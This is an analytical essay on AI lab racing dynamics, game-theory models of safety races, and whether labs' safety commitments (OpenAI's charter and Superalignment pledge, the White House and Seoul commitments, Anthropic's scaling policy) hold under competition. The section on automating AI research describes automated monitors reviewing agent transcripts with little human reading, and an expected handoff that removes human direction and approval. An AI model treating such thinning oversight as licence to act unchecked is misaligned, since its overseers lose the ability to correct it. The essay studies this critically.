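Cures have played little part in this story so far. Aguirre questions whether new medicines require AGI or just AI. The best example on his side is AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which earned two of its creators a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. It can't run a company or write a computer virus. A lab that cared mainly about disease could build more systems like it, for instance to predict which drugs will be toxic, and people would be in much less danger of losing control of them. (Some narrow tools would still be dangerous in the wrong hands, since a model that predicts toxicity could help somebody design a poison.)

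But AlphaFold2 owed a lot to more general research. Lotfi and colleagues trace its design back to attention, a technique that came out of work on translation. Predicting protein shapes was also an unusually good problem for AI. Biologists had spent half a century working out well over 100,000 structures that a model could learn from, and a regular contest scored new predictions. Most medical questions don't have comparable data or a comparable contest.

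A general model can help with those questions by reading papers, writing analysis code and suggesting experiments. In 2025 Google tested a "co-scientist" built on its general model, Gemini. The co-scientist proposed existing drugs as treatments for a form of leukaemia, and some of them worked against cancer cells in the laboratory. General models have since produced major results in mathematics, including proofs of conjectures that people had failed to prove for decades, so that work did not need a specialised system.

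These results strongly support using general models in science, but they are weaker evidence that a more capable general model is the quickest route to cures, because drugs, unlike proofs, must go through clinical trials. A lab whose overriding aim was curing disease would probably use both kinds of system. It would help to know how each lab divides staff time and compute between biology and programming, but labs don't publish this.

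### Should AGI be the goal at all?

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that focusing on AGI makes it harder for the field to choose good goals. Several of the six traps they describe affect the direction of research. People who use the same word for different things can wrongly believe that they agree. A goal can also become dominant through luck or financial rewards, whatever its merits, and developers who call a system "general" can put off deciding what it is for. In December 2024, reports emerged that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to count AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits, a condition that does not appear in OpenAI's charter.

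Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want the field to pursue many specific goals instead of AGI. They also want it to spread compute more evenly across different approaches, and to let other disciplines and the people affected help choose the goals.

One answer is to keep AGI as the goal but define it better. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed levels of AGI, modelled on the levels for self-driving cars, so that people could attach particular risks to each level. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede that work like this might avoid the traps. But they argue that people want AGI as a goal mostly because it unifies the field, which conflicts with having many goals, and that the word would encourage hype however it was defined.

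I think a better defence doesn't depend on definitions. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that general methods that use more computing power keep beating methods built on human knowledge of a particular problem. If he's right, pursuing generality is the fastest way to reach many specific goals, and a field that divided its compute evenly among those goals might make less progress on all of them. The recent results in mathematics favour his view, but they don't settle who should choose the goals, which matters more as a single system becomes able to do more.

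Dropping the term "AGI" might not change much. In his 2026 principles, which Euronews read as a move away from AGI, Altman still defended buying huge amounts of compute.

### Why automate AI research first?

The clearest case of labs choosing a direction is their decision to automate their own work. In October 2025, Altman said that OpenAI's goal was to have an automated AI research "intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, though he added that the company might totally fail. The goal is specific, but achieving it would first speed up AI development, and any cures for disease would have to come later.

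The public-spirited reason for automating AI research first is that an automated researcher could speed up everything else, including safety work. In 2023, OpenAI said it planned to build an automated alignment researcher. Labs also have practical advantages because they know the work well, have records of how their own staff did it, and can check many of the results by running code.

Competition also influences which capabilities labs pursue. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) was written for Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, and collects statements by the labs. Companies expect that once models help to build their successors, an early advantage could grow into "a durable lead in AI itself". A lab that believes this has a strong incentive to reach that point first, even if it would prefer everybody to go slower.

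The incentive also gets stronger as automation proceeds. Pistillo and colleagues point to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If agents take over a share *p* of the work and do it *s* times as fast as people, the whole process speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Suppose agents work ten times as fast. Automating half of the work makes the whole process 1.8 times as fast, automating 90% makes it 5.3 times as fast, and automating all of it makes it ten times as fast. The last tenth therefore adds more speed than the first nine tenths did. Anthropic reports that sessions with its model Claude spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person. If the last jobs left to people are reviewing and approving the agents' work, the pressure to automate will be greatest exactly where people provide oversight. (The formula does exaggerate the gain if experiments take just as long to run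 whoever designs them.)

By November 2026 agents were doing most of the routine work. Claude wrote more than 90% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase, and about 30,000 agents were working there at any one time in August. OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each human workday. These numbers measure the quantity of work. Progress has sped up by much less, and METR estimates the speedup at Anthropic at about a factor of two.

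Agents also did most of the reviewing. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. Since the monitors flag only one or two transcripts in a thousand, people read about one in one to two million of all transcripts.

People still made the big decisions, such as which broad research directions to follow and whether to release a model. But Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Outsiders can't easily say whether OpenAI met its September target of building an AI "intern", because the term is vague, but both companies seem to have had a tireless assistant that needed supervision.

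Pistillo and colleagues write that companies expect a complete handoff between 2027 and 2028, with no person directing, reviewing or authorising the work. This may conflate automating the work with removing human oversight of it. OpenAI could build an automated researcher by March 2028 and still require a person to approve every large training run. It is much less certain that the company would keep that rule if a rival dropped it.

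OpenAI and Anthropic have different founding stories, but both are trying to automate AI research, as the incentive explanation predicts. They are doing so even though OpenAI has warned that people could lose "practical control over AI development", and most of the researchers whom Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed counted this automation among the most severe risks from AI. But shared beliefs could also explain the common goal, because Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI and brought many of its ideas with them. One of those beliefs is that automating AI research is the quickest way to automate biology and everything else. That is a good reason to do it first only if people can still direct the research once it speeds up, and Pistillo and colleagues quote one frontier lab's admission that it doesn't yet know how to get all the way there safely.

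## Why do labs that fear a race still race?

OpenAI and Anthropic are both automating AI research, though both warn about where it could lead. A lab can do this even if its leaders are sincere in their warnings and don't care about profit. An example with made-up numbers shows how.

Two equally skilled labs are trying to build very powerful AI. If both work carefully, each has a 50% chance of finishing first, and the winner's AI has a 90% chance of being safe and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. A lab that hurries while its rival stays careful finishes first 70% of the time, but its AI is safe only 80% of the time. If both hurry, each is back to a 50% chance of finishing first. Neither lab wants money. Each scores the outcome for the world, giving 100 to safe AI in its own hands, 0 to a catastrophe, and only 40 to safe AI in its rival's hands, because it expects the rival to misuse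 the power. One lab's average scores are then:

| | Rival is careful | Rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| Lab is careful | 63 | 49.4 |
| Lab hurries | 66.8 | 56 |

The lab gets a better score by hurrying, whatever the rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so both hurry. The chance of catastrophe doubles to 20%, neither lab is more likely to win than if both had held back, and each scores 56 instead of 63. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both would prefer that neither had.

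To find the general condition, let *p* be the lab's chance of finishing first if it is careful and Δ*p* the extra chance it gets by hurrying. Let *s* be the chance that its AI is safe if it hurries, and Δ*s* the safety it gives up. The rival's AI is safe with probability *q*, and the lab values a safe rival victory at a fraction *v* of its own. Hurrying is better if

$$\Delta p\,(s - qv) > p\,\Delta s$$

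The left side is the extra chance of winning from hurrying, multiplied by how much better the lab thinks its own victory would be than the rival's. The right side is the extra risk of catastrophe in races the lab would have won anyway. The condition does not include money. With the numbers above, a lab facing a careful rival will hurry if it values that rival's victory at less than about 61% of its own. If the rival is already hurrying, the threshold rises to 81%.

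A lab that puts the value between 61% and 81% would rather stay careful if its rival does, and hurry only if its rival hurries. This is a stag hunt, named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only by working together. Labs in a stag hunt need assurance that the other will stay careful, while labs in a prisoner's dilemma need something that penalizes hurrying. Much of the argument about AI races is over which of these games the labs are playing.

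A lab may also hurry even if it would be just as happy for its rival to succeed (*v* = 1). If it thinks the rival's AI would be safe only half the time, the left side is 0.06 and the right side is 0.05, so it hurries. A lab that believes it is behind, perhaps because it follows Musk's advice to overestimate its rivals, has a small *p*, which makes the right side smaller.

The reasoning is most likely to go wrong in estimating Δ*p*, the extra chance of winning. If the rival notices and speeds up too, that extra chance disappears and the lab has given up safety for nothing.

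### How hostility, numbers and information change the risk

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) extended this reasoning to any number of teams. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, which is safe with probability *s*. A team gets 1 if it builds a safe AI, 1 − *e* if another team does, and 0 if there is a catastrophe, so *e* measures hostility between teams. (The labs in the example above have *e* = 0.6.) When μ is large, capability decides the race and a team gains little by lowering its safety.

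Suppose first that nobody knows how capable anyone is, themselves included. If one of *n* teams reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth *s* × *e* more to it than a rival's win. But the team would have won one race in *n* anyway, and those wins are now riskier, at a cost of ε/*n*. The two effects balance at

$$s = \frac{\mu}{e\,n}$$

or at full safety, if the formula gives more than 1. With μ and *e* both at 0.6, two teams choose a safety level of 50% and five teams choose 20%. If the two teams halve their hostility, both choose full safety. Making friends with a rival can therefore do as much good as removing several rivals.

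Surprisingly, knowing more about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. When two teams are as hostile as the model allows (*e* = 1) and μ = 2, both choose full safety if neither knows any capabilities. The chance of catastrophe rises to 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and to 42% if each knows both.

A team that discovers it is weak has little chance of winning safely, so it gambles. When both teams' capabilities are public, the stronger team always wins, but its lead limits how much safety it can maintain. If the lead is tiny, it has to cut safety almost to nothing to stay in front. Without this information, both teams are safer because neither knows it is in a close race. In some circumstances, such as when hostility is low and skill matters little, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own.

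### A race with a calendar

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, which doesn't include how long the work takes, teams choose how much safety to give up. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the length of the race, from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of the three labs chooses what share of its compute goes to capability research and keeps that share throughout. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest goes to customers. In the baseline, racing labs put 50% of their compute into capability research and finish in 18 months.

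Compute doubles every six months in this baseline, and quadrupling the compute used for research doubles its speed. A lab that chooses a research share of *x* percent then finishes after *T* months, where

$$2^{T/12} = 1 + \sqrt{\frac{50}{x}}\,\left(2^{18/12} - 1\right)$$

If a lab cuts its research share from 50% to 25%, the square root is about 1.41 and the bracket about 1.83, so the right side comes to 3.59 and *T* is 22.1 months. Halving the share delays the lab by only about four months, both because of the square root and because a slower lab reaches each later stage with more chips than it would have had at full speed.

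In the model, the danger at any moment depends on how capable the AI is and how fast its capability is growing, and it falls as safety knowledge accumulates. A year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. Delay therefore helps by giving researchers time to learn, but it also means living longer with any dangerous systems that already exist. Over 18 months of development at full speed, the cumulative probability of catastrophe is 75%.

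A catastrophe at any lab would wipe out what all three hope to own. If one lab speeds up, it bears only a third of the expected loss that its extra speed causes the labs, and the other two bear the rest. This is the hazard externality, the part of the risk created by one lab's speed that falls on everyone else. (Gan counts only the labs' losses. For the public, the externality is far larger.)

Finally, the lab that wins commercial leadership gets a prize worth half of what the labs stand to own at the end. Arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning but doesn't guarantee it. A one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. A lab with that lead over two rivals who are level with each other wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three are level.

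Each lab weighs these things when deciding whether to accept one more month of delay. Let *V* be the amount by which that month would reduce total danger. A rule binding all *N* labs would be set to maximise their joint profits, so they would keep slowing down until *V* fell to *r*, the monthly cost of being paid later. A racing lab accepts the delay only if

$$V \geq N r + \kappa (N-1)\pi$$

where κ is the strength of the contest and π is the prize's share of the labs' total value. With *N* = 3, *r* = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the right side is 0.75% plus 7.5%, or about 8.3%. Racing labs therefore require a month of delay to do 33 times as much good as labs under a common rule would.

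| Case | Research share | Months | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Common rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| Separate choices, but speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Four racing labs | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |

The common rule nearly halts research, since its share of 0.06% is less than 1/800 of the racing share. AI still surpasses human scientists in 69 months because compute keeps doubling, growing nearly 3,000-fold in that time. That figure depends heavily on the assumption that compute keeps doubling, but a real agreement that stopped most research would probably also slow chip purchases.

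Gan also calculates how much of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule comes from the contest. Stopping speed from affecting who wins the prize removes 91% of the difference if done first, but only 39% if done after making each lab count all the danger it causes. The average of these two figures is 65%, or 44% if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. The contest and the uncounted danger amplify each other, because a lab that ignores two thirds of the harm from speed is freer to pursue the prize.

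Racing labs also respond to gains in safety by going faster, which offsets some of the gain. If all three must devote 25% of their compute to safety instead of 5%, they take compute from customers to raise their capability research to 75%, and the risk falls only to 54%. In this model, the White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026 has the same limitation, because it calls for safety controls but leaves each lab free to choose its speed.

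### How far can these numbers be trusted?

The 18 months, the 75% and the three labs come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing labs would use half of their compute for capability research, then set the strength of the contest to produce that share. The model can therefore show how much difference a common rule would make if real labs raced at this speed, but not whether they do. The labs would take 29 months if the contest were half as strong, and under 15 if it were twice as strong.

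The contest result also assumes that catastrophe is fairly likely. If its probability at full speed is below about 12%, impatience and the hazard externality alone push labs past a research share of 50%, however weak the contest. The AI researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed gave median estimates of 5% to 10%. Those estimates weren't for a full-speed takeoff, so the comparison is rough. Still, labs whose leaders share the typical researcher's view of the risk might race in this model even if being first won them nothing.

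Each lab in the model also picks one share at the start and keeps it, whatever it learns about its rivals or its own systems. A lab therefore can't make its restraint depend on what it sees other labs do.

### What happens if one lab slows down alone?

If one of Gan's three labs adopts the common rule's tiny research share and the other two are free to respond, they slow down a little, cutting their own research shares from 50% to 35%. With one lab behind, each of the other two already expects a larger share of the prize, so an extra month's lead adds proportionally less. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that a rule for all three would achieve. If the first lab instead cuts its research share only to 10%, the other two barely react and the risk falls to 68%.

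This effect is weak compared with that of a common rule. But cutting the chance of a catastrophe by 18 percentage points would be an enormous achievement for one company, so the result doesn't support the claim that a lab's restraint makes no difference because others will take its place.

Most of the reduction, though, comes from assuming that each lab is responsible for a third of the danger. When one lab nearly stops, almost a third of the danger goes away, which alone would bring the risk down to about 61%. The rivals' response accounts for only the last 4 percentage points. If the danger came from the world's most advanced system instead, and a lab level with its rivals stopped completely, the danger would stay the same unless the rivals slowed down too. Replaceability therefore depends partly on whether each additional frontier lab adds its own chance of disaster or the leader determines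 the risk for everyone.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, are more hopeful about restraint. In their model, companies divide scarce resources between speed and safety. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, if one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down as well, and all of them can be better off. In Gan's model, small acts of restraint slow rivals only if the prize is large compared with what the labs would own anyway. If the prize is small, rivals speed up. Gan's baseline lies exactly on the dividing line. Neither prediction has been tested on real labs, and the commitment must be convincing because a rival that doubts it has no reason to respond.

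The two models agree more closely about the effect of the number of competitors. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that dividing the same resources among more companies shifts them from safety to speed. Above a critical number of companies, they all keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. A company that dropped out would still suffer from a catastrophe caused by someone else, so companies "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins", as Dziuda puts it. Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it makes AGI safer only when there are few enough companies that each still expects to benefit from it.

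In *The Suicide Region*, Tan examines a similar puzzle about countries. Under standard theory, investors should wait when a project is very uncertain, but the United States and China are investing faster while acknowledging that AGI could cause a global catastrophe.

These results weaken the case for starting a lab out of fear of the existing ones, as several founders did. The new lab may be more careful than its rivals, but it also gives each of them another competitor. In Gan's baseline, adding a fourth lab raises the risk from 75% to 81%. A founder would have to believe that the new lab's better conduct lowers the risk by more than its effect on the other labs' conduct raises it.

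### Could labs slow down by publishing everything?

Gan finds, surprisingly, that complete openness would slow the race as much as a common rule. If every lab published each capability finding immediately, no lab could get ahead, so there would be no contest. The hazard externality would also disappear, because any lab's research would bring forward every lab's arrival and the danger together. Each lab would then face the same trade-off as the whole industry when deciding how much research to do, and would choose the same slow pace.

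This contradicts the usual view that openness speeds up a field. In Gan's model, the pace of shared research depends on the average of the labs' research shares, so three labs that pool their findings advance no faster than one lab working alone. The model leaves out what labs save by learning from one another's results, which is the main reason to expect openness to speed up research. The result is therefore about incentives, in that publishing weakens a lab's motive to hurry. Publishing may also let each unit of effort achieve more.

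Gan names other obstacles. If labs published even a few months late, some of the competition would return, and private research would give them another way to get ahead. Foreign rivals could also read the findings.

Sharing the winner's gains would reduce the incentive to race more directly. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* studies agreements in which companies promise in advance to do this. As long as no clear leader has emerged, such an agreement can in theory guarantee full safety and leave every company better off, and companies gain most from joining when the race is most dangerous. Timing will probably be the difficulty, because a lab that thinks it is winning has little reason to share, and many labs seem to think they are.

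### When fear keeps both companies slow

Selfish companies may also restrain each other without any agreement. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that care only about profit. Each can see what the other is doing and change its own speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a steady fraction *g* of the companies' top speed. AI poses no danger while it stays within what safety research can handle. If the leading company's AI goes further, it risks a disaster that would permanently end both companies' profits.

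A company at top speed increases its own profits at a rate α and reduces its rival's at a rate β. In the simplest version, the yearly risk is a constant λ whenever AI has outrun safety. The outcome then depends on two cutoffs:

- if λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the companies can't keep pacing and racing is stable;
- if λ is between the cutoffs, racing and pacing are both stable;
- if λ is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is stable and all-out racing isn't.

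For example, let α be 40% a year, β 30%, and let safety advance at half of top speed. The cutoffs are then 5% and 20% a year. The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth the companies would gain by racing together instead of pacing together. The upper cutoff is the profit growth a company loses by slowing down while its rival keeps racing.

Between 5% and 20%, two companies with the same profits and the same fears could either race or keep to a safe pace, depending on what each expects of the other. When they keep to a safe pace, it is because each knows that breaking away would set off a race. This outcome is much more encouraging than the prisoner's dilemma at the start of the section. It requires no goodwill, but the companies must believe that the risk is large and that a disaster would hurt them too.

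For pacing to hold, labs must also be able to see each other's progress. Labs use their newest models internally before releasing them, so a rival may learn about a breakthrough months late. If the delay is long enough, a company that secretly speeds up can gain a lasting lead before its rivals find out. With a discount rate of 20% a year and the numbers above, pacing at a yearly risk of 6% breaks down if a company can hide its progress for more than about five months. At a risk of 10%, pacing holds with delays of up to 28 months. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who work inside labs, such as METR, could shorten the delay.

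Information helps Fudenberg and Koh's companies because they see a rival speed up and can still respond. It harms Armstrong's teams because they find out who is ahead and then make a single choice. An evaluator who reports on unreleased models would supply both kinds of information, telling a lab that its rival is keeping to the agreed pace and that the race is close. Which effect would be larger is an open question, and probably depends on whether the labs had agreed beforehand how to respond.

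Trust is the other requirement. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei agreed, but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) opens with this exchange and models two companies that each suspect the other will never stop, whatever the danger. In this model, stopping is permanent. If trust is low enough, both companies race until disaster strikes. With moderate trust, they might stop at once or never. Detecting a rival's decision to stop somewhat faster can make matters worse, because each company is then tempted to wait for the other to stop first. Once detection is fast enough, this temptation fades and stopping early becomes stable again.

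### Is it better to stay ahead or to stop racing?

The case for keeping a lead is usually about countries. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets it out in detail before rejecting it. Supporters argue that AGI may be feasible soon, and that whoever controls it first could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. They say a democracy would be in grave danger if an authoritarian state got there first, and that at least one such state may be trying. They also argue that a faster country gets the medical and economic benefits sooner, and that safety researchers need advanced models to study and to use in their work. If AI speeds up AI research, a small lead could also become a huge one. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who made this case in 2024, called hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful", as quoted in *The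 AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*.

The models give this case some support. When capabilities are public in Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the hostility between developers (*e*), up to full safety. At a hostility of 0.6, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of 50% and a lead of 0.6 allows full safety. A careful leader can use its head start to check its systems while others catch up. If it gives up that lead, a less careful developer may decide how much checking is enough. This is the best version of the argument about a worse rival, because the reason for moving fast now is to have time to move slowly later.

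Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that the leader would be in danger too. Even a perfectly obedient AGI could be misused, or lead a rival to attack while it still can. Laws, treaties and public debate can't speed up much to keep pace with AI. Much safety research consists of testing whether a system is dangerous, which helps only if someone can then stop development. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before the next one replaces it.

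They also doubt that a lead would last, and a short-lived lead is not worth much risk. A well-resourced state could steal a model or sabotage a data centre, and rivals can learn from a model's outputs.

They illustrate their reply by revising a table of payoffs. At first a country gets 4 for racing alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival races, which is a prisoner's dilemma. They lower the payoff for mutual racing to 1 because of the added danger, and the payoff for racing alone to 3 because winning might not bring dominance. They then raise the payoff for mutual restraint to 5 because cooperation has benefits of its own. The result is a stag hunt, in which neither country wants to race if it expects the other to hold back.

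The numbers in the table only rank the outcomes by preference, so they don't measure how dangerous a race is. If mutual racing were more dangerous, the dilemma would remain, because a country would still rather race alone than join in restraint. The dilemma ends only if winning alone would leave a country no better off than if nobody raced.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 post, works out when that happens. Let *W* be how good it is to win and *D* how bad a catastrophe is, both compared with nobody building the AI. A side that expects its rival to hold back should hold back too if the probability of catastrophe is above

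$$\frac{W}{W + D}$$

If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. Several lab leaders have given estimates of 10% or more, so by their own figures they may be in a stag hunt. But a commenter on the post points out that a leader who expects AI to cure ageing could value winning very highly. If winning is as good as catastrophe is bad, the threshold is 50%. Cautious and eager leaders may therefore disagree as much about the value of success as about the probability of failure.

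Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what to do if a rival is certain to race. They think such certainty is unrealistic, and that racing makes the rival more likely to race too. In 2025 they could cite research that found little evidence of a Chinese race to AGI. This is a good reason for a government not to start a race, but it is less useful to a frontier lab, whose competitors are already spending billions to get ahead. For a lab, the argument depends on whether its rivals would respond to restraint, and the models give different results on that.

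The argument for keeping a lead also has a gap. Labs use it to justify moving fast now so that they can be cautious later, but a lead makes nobody safer until the leader uses it to slow down. When several labs are close together, a leader that slows down for six months may lose its lead. A lab that relies on this argument should be able to say how large a lead it needs and what it will do if it never gets one.

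## Do written commitments hold when they cost speed?

A lab can answer questions like these in writing before the answers would slow its work. Frontier labs have published many promises about when they would stop, share or hold back, and several of those promises have since become hard to keep without losing speed.

Four things make such a promise bind. It has a clear trigger, so everyone knows when the company must act. Someone outside the company can see whether it has acted. Breaking the promise brings a penalty. And changing the text costs the company something too, so it can't escape by rewriting. Let *C* be what a company would lose by keeping its promise, *p* the chance that somebody detects and proves a breach, *F* the penalty, and *R* the cost of changing the text. A company that considers only its own interests will keep the promise if

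$$C < \min(pF,\ R)$$

Vague wording lowers *p*, because nobody can prove a breach without knowing what the company promised. If a company can edit its promise without consequence, *R* is zero, and even a huge penalty for breaking the promise makes no difference. Leaders who believe in their stated goals might keep a promise that fails this test.

### OpenAI's promise to step aside

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It left the details to case-by-case agreements but gave a typical trigger, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

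OpenAI later offered the clause as a reason to trust the company. *Planning for AGI and beyond* lists the clause and the cap on investors' returns as parts of a structure that aligns OpenAI's incentives with a good outcome. OpenAI gave up the cap when it restructured in 2025.

OpenAI has never announced that a rival met the condition, though Amodei has suggested that powerful AI could arrive within those two years, and Anthropic would certainly call itself safety-conscious. OpenAI decides whether a rival shares its values and will get there "before we do". In a close race, every lab can believe it is level or ahead, so the clause applies only to a lab that accepts it has lost.

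The clause therefore has a weak trigger, no outsider checks whether OpenAI complies, and there is no penalty for breaking it. Euronews noticed that Altman's April 2026 principles left the promise out, and took this to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside, but the clause was still on the charter page in June. OpenAI has not broken or withdrawn the promise, so it has never had to defend doing either.

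### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI started a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years. Keeping this promise would have directly slowed product development, because a chip running safety experiments can't train the next product at the same time.

Less than a year later, Fortune (2024) reported from half a dozen people familiar with the team that it never received close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. A *New Yorker* investigation put the team's share at 1–2%, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*. The team's leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing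 against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get compute.

OpenAI told US senators that summer that it had always meant the pledge to cover safety work across the company, not just one team. This is partly supported by the original announcement, where OpenAI wrote that many teams would contribute. But OpenAI published no figures for the other teams either, so nobody outside the company could check.

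The wording was also much looser than it looked. One of Fortune's sources, quoted by Quartz, didn't know whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year. "Secured to date" matters even more, because it ties the promise to the compute of July 2023. Suppose OpenAI's compute tripled every year. A fifth of the 2023 amount, reserved for all four years, would then come to about 11% of the company's compute in the first year but only 1.1% over the whole period. On the 5% reading, it would be under 3% in the first year. The reported 1–2% falls short either way, though on the second reading not by very much. (If "secured" included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not received, all of these shares would be higher.)

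### Promises to governments

The White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from seven AI companies in July 2023, from eight more companies that September, and from Apple a year later. The companies promised, among other things, to have their models tested for dangerous abilities, to share information about risks, and to protect their model weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy a model. None of the commitments named a level of danger at which a company had to stop, so they are a fairly easy test of whether companies keep promises that slow them down.

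In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments. They gave a company a point for each indicator supported by documents it had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs, agreed on 76% of them, and settled the rest with their colleagues.

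The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%) and Google (77%), and Apple scored lowest at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17% and 11 companies at zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but only the lower figure matches the individual companies' scores.) The average for rewarding outsiders who report flaws was 34%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government. All 16 companies had described what their models could do, but they would want to tell customers that anyway.

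A zero in this study means that a company showed no public evidence of keeping a commitment, not that it broke it. The companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, and publishing details of how a lab guards its model weights could help a thief. High scores can mislead too. The average score for watermarking was 92%, largely because many of the companies don't make the images or audio they had promised to watermark. OpenAI got the highest score in a period when it was refusing chips to its own safety team, although it lost the point for empowering its trust and safety teams.

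Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments. The White House set up no way to monitor the companies, and much of the wording was so general that it's hard to say what would have counted as a breach. They recommend precise promises tailored to each kind of company, with evidence the public can check. Those would also be sensible standards for the White House accord of September 2026.

The promises at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 were tougher. Sixteen companies, and later four more, agreed to publish safety frameworks that defined intolerable risks. They promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below their own thresholds. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in February 2025.

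About a year after that deadline, GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counted twelve companies with such frameworks, so at least eight of the twenty signatories had none that met GovAI's description. Signatories that published a framework have sometimes been slow to report on particular models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its detailed safety report weeks later. Sixty British legislators accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises, which the company denied. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, graded eight companies on a wider range of safety practices in December 2025 and gave none higher than a C+.

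Companies wrote their own thresholds under the Seoul agreement, so whether it slows anyone down depends on those texts.

### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy set levels of safeguards based on what a model could do. If a model could give real help to someone making a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic had to adopt the stricter safeguards known as ASL-3. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the central promise, that Anthropic would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind.

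The policy always had an exception for what other developers might do, and that exception grew.

| Version | What Anthropic would do if safeguards fell behind | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Pause | An extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling recklessly |
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Not train or deploy the model | Might lower its standard if a rival passed the same threshold without equivalent safeguards |
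| 3.0 (February 2026) | Delay only if it has a clear lead, or if every leading rival has strong safeguards | In all other cases, no promise to delay |

Other labs wrote similar exceptions. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Its conditions for doing so included publicly acknowledging the change and keeping its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Google DeepMind wrote that its own adoption of protective measures might depend on whether others adopted them. A single company that neglected safeguards could therefore lead three others to loosen their rules.

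Smaller edits also show how easily a lab can change its written commitments. After the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) admitted to some minor lapses, such as finishing a round of tests three days late, and extended the time allowed between tests from three months to six. On May 14, 2025, eight days before releasing the first model that had to meet the ASL-3 security standard, it narrowed the standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called the revision minor, and perhaps it was, but a requirement does not tightly bind a company that can revise it days before it applies.

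Changing the policy takes effort and draws attention. Anthropic's board must approve each new version after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, and the company publishes every version with a log of changes. The press and some of the company's former allies noticed the February 2026 rewrite. Still, by July 2026 Anthropic had issued nine versions, five of them that year.

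### Was it competition or a bad first draft?

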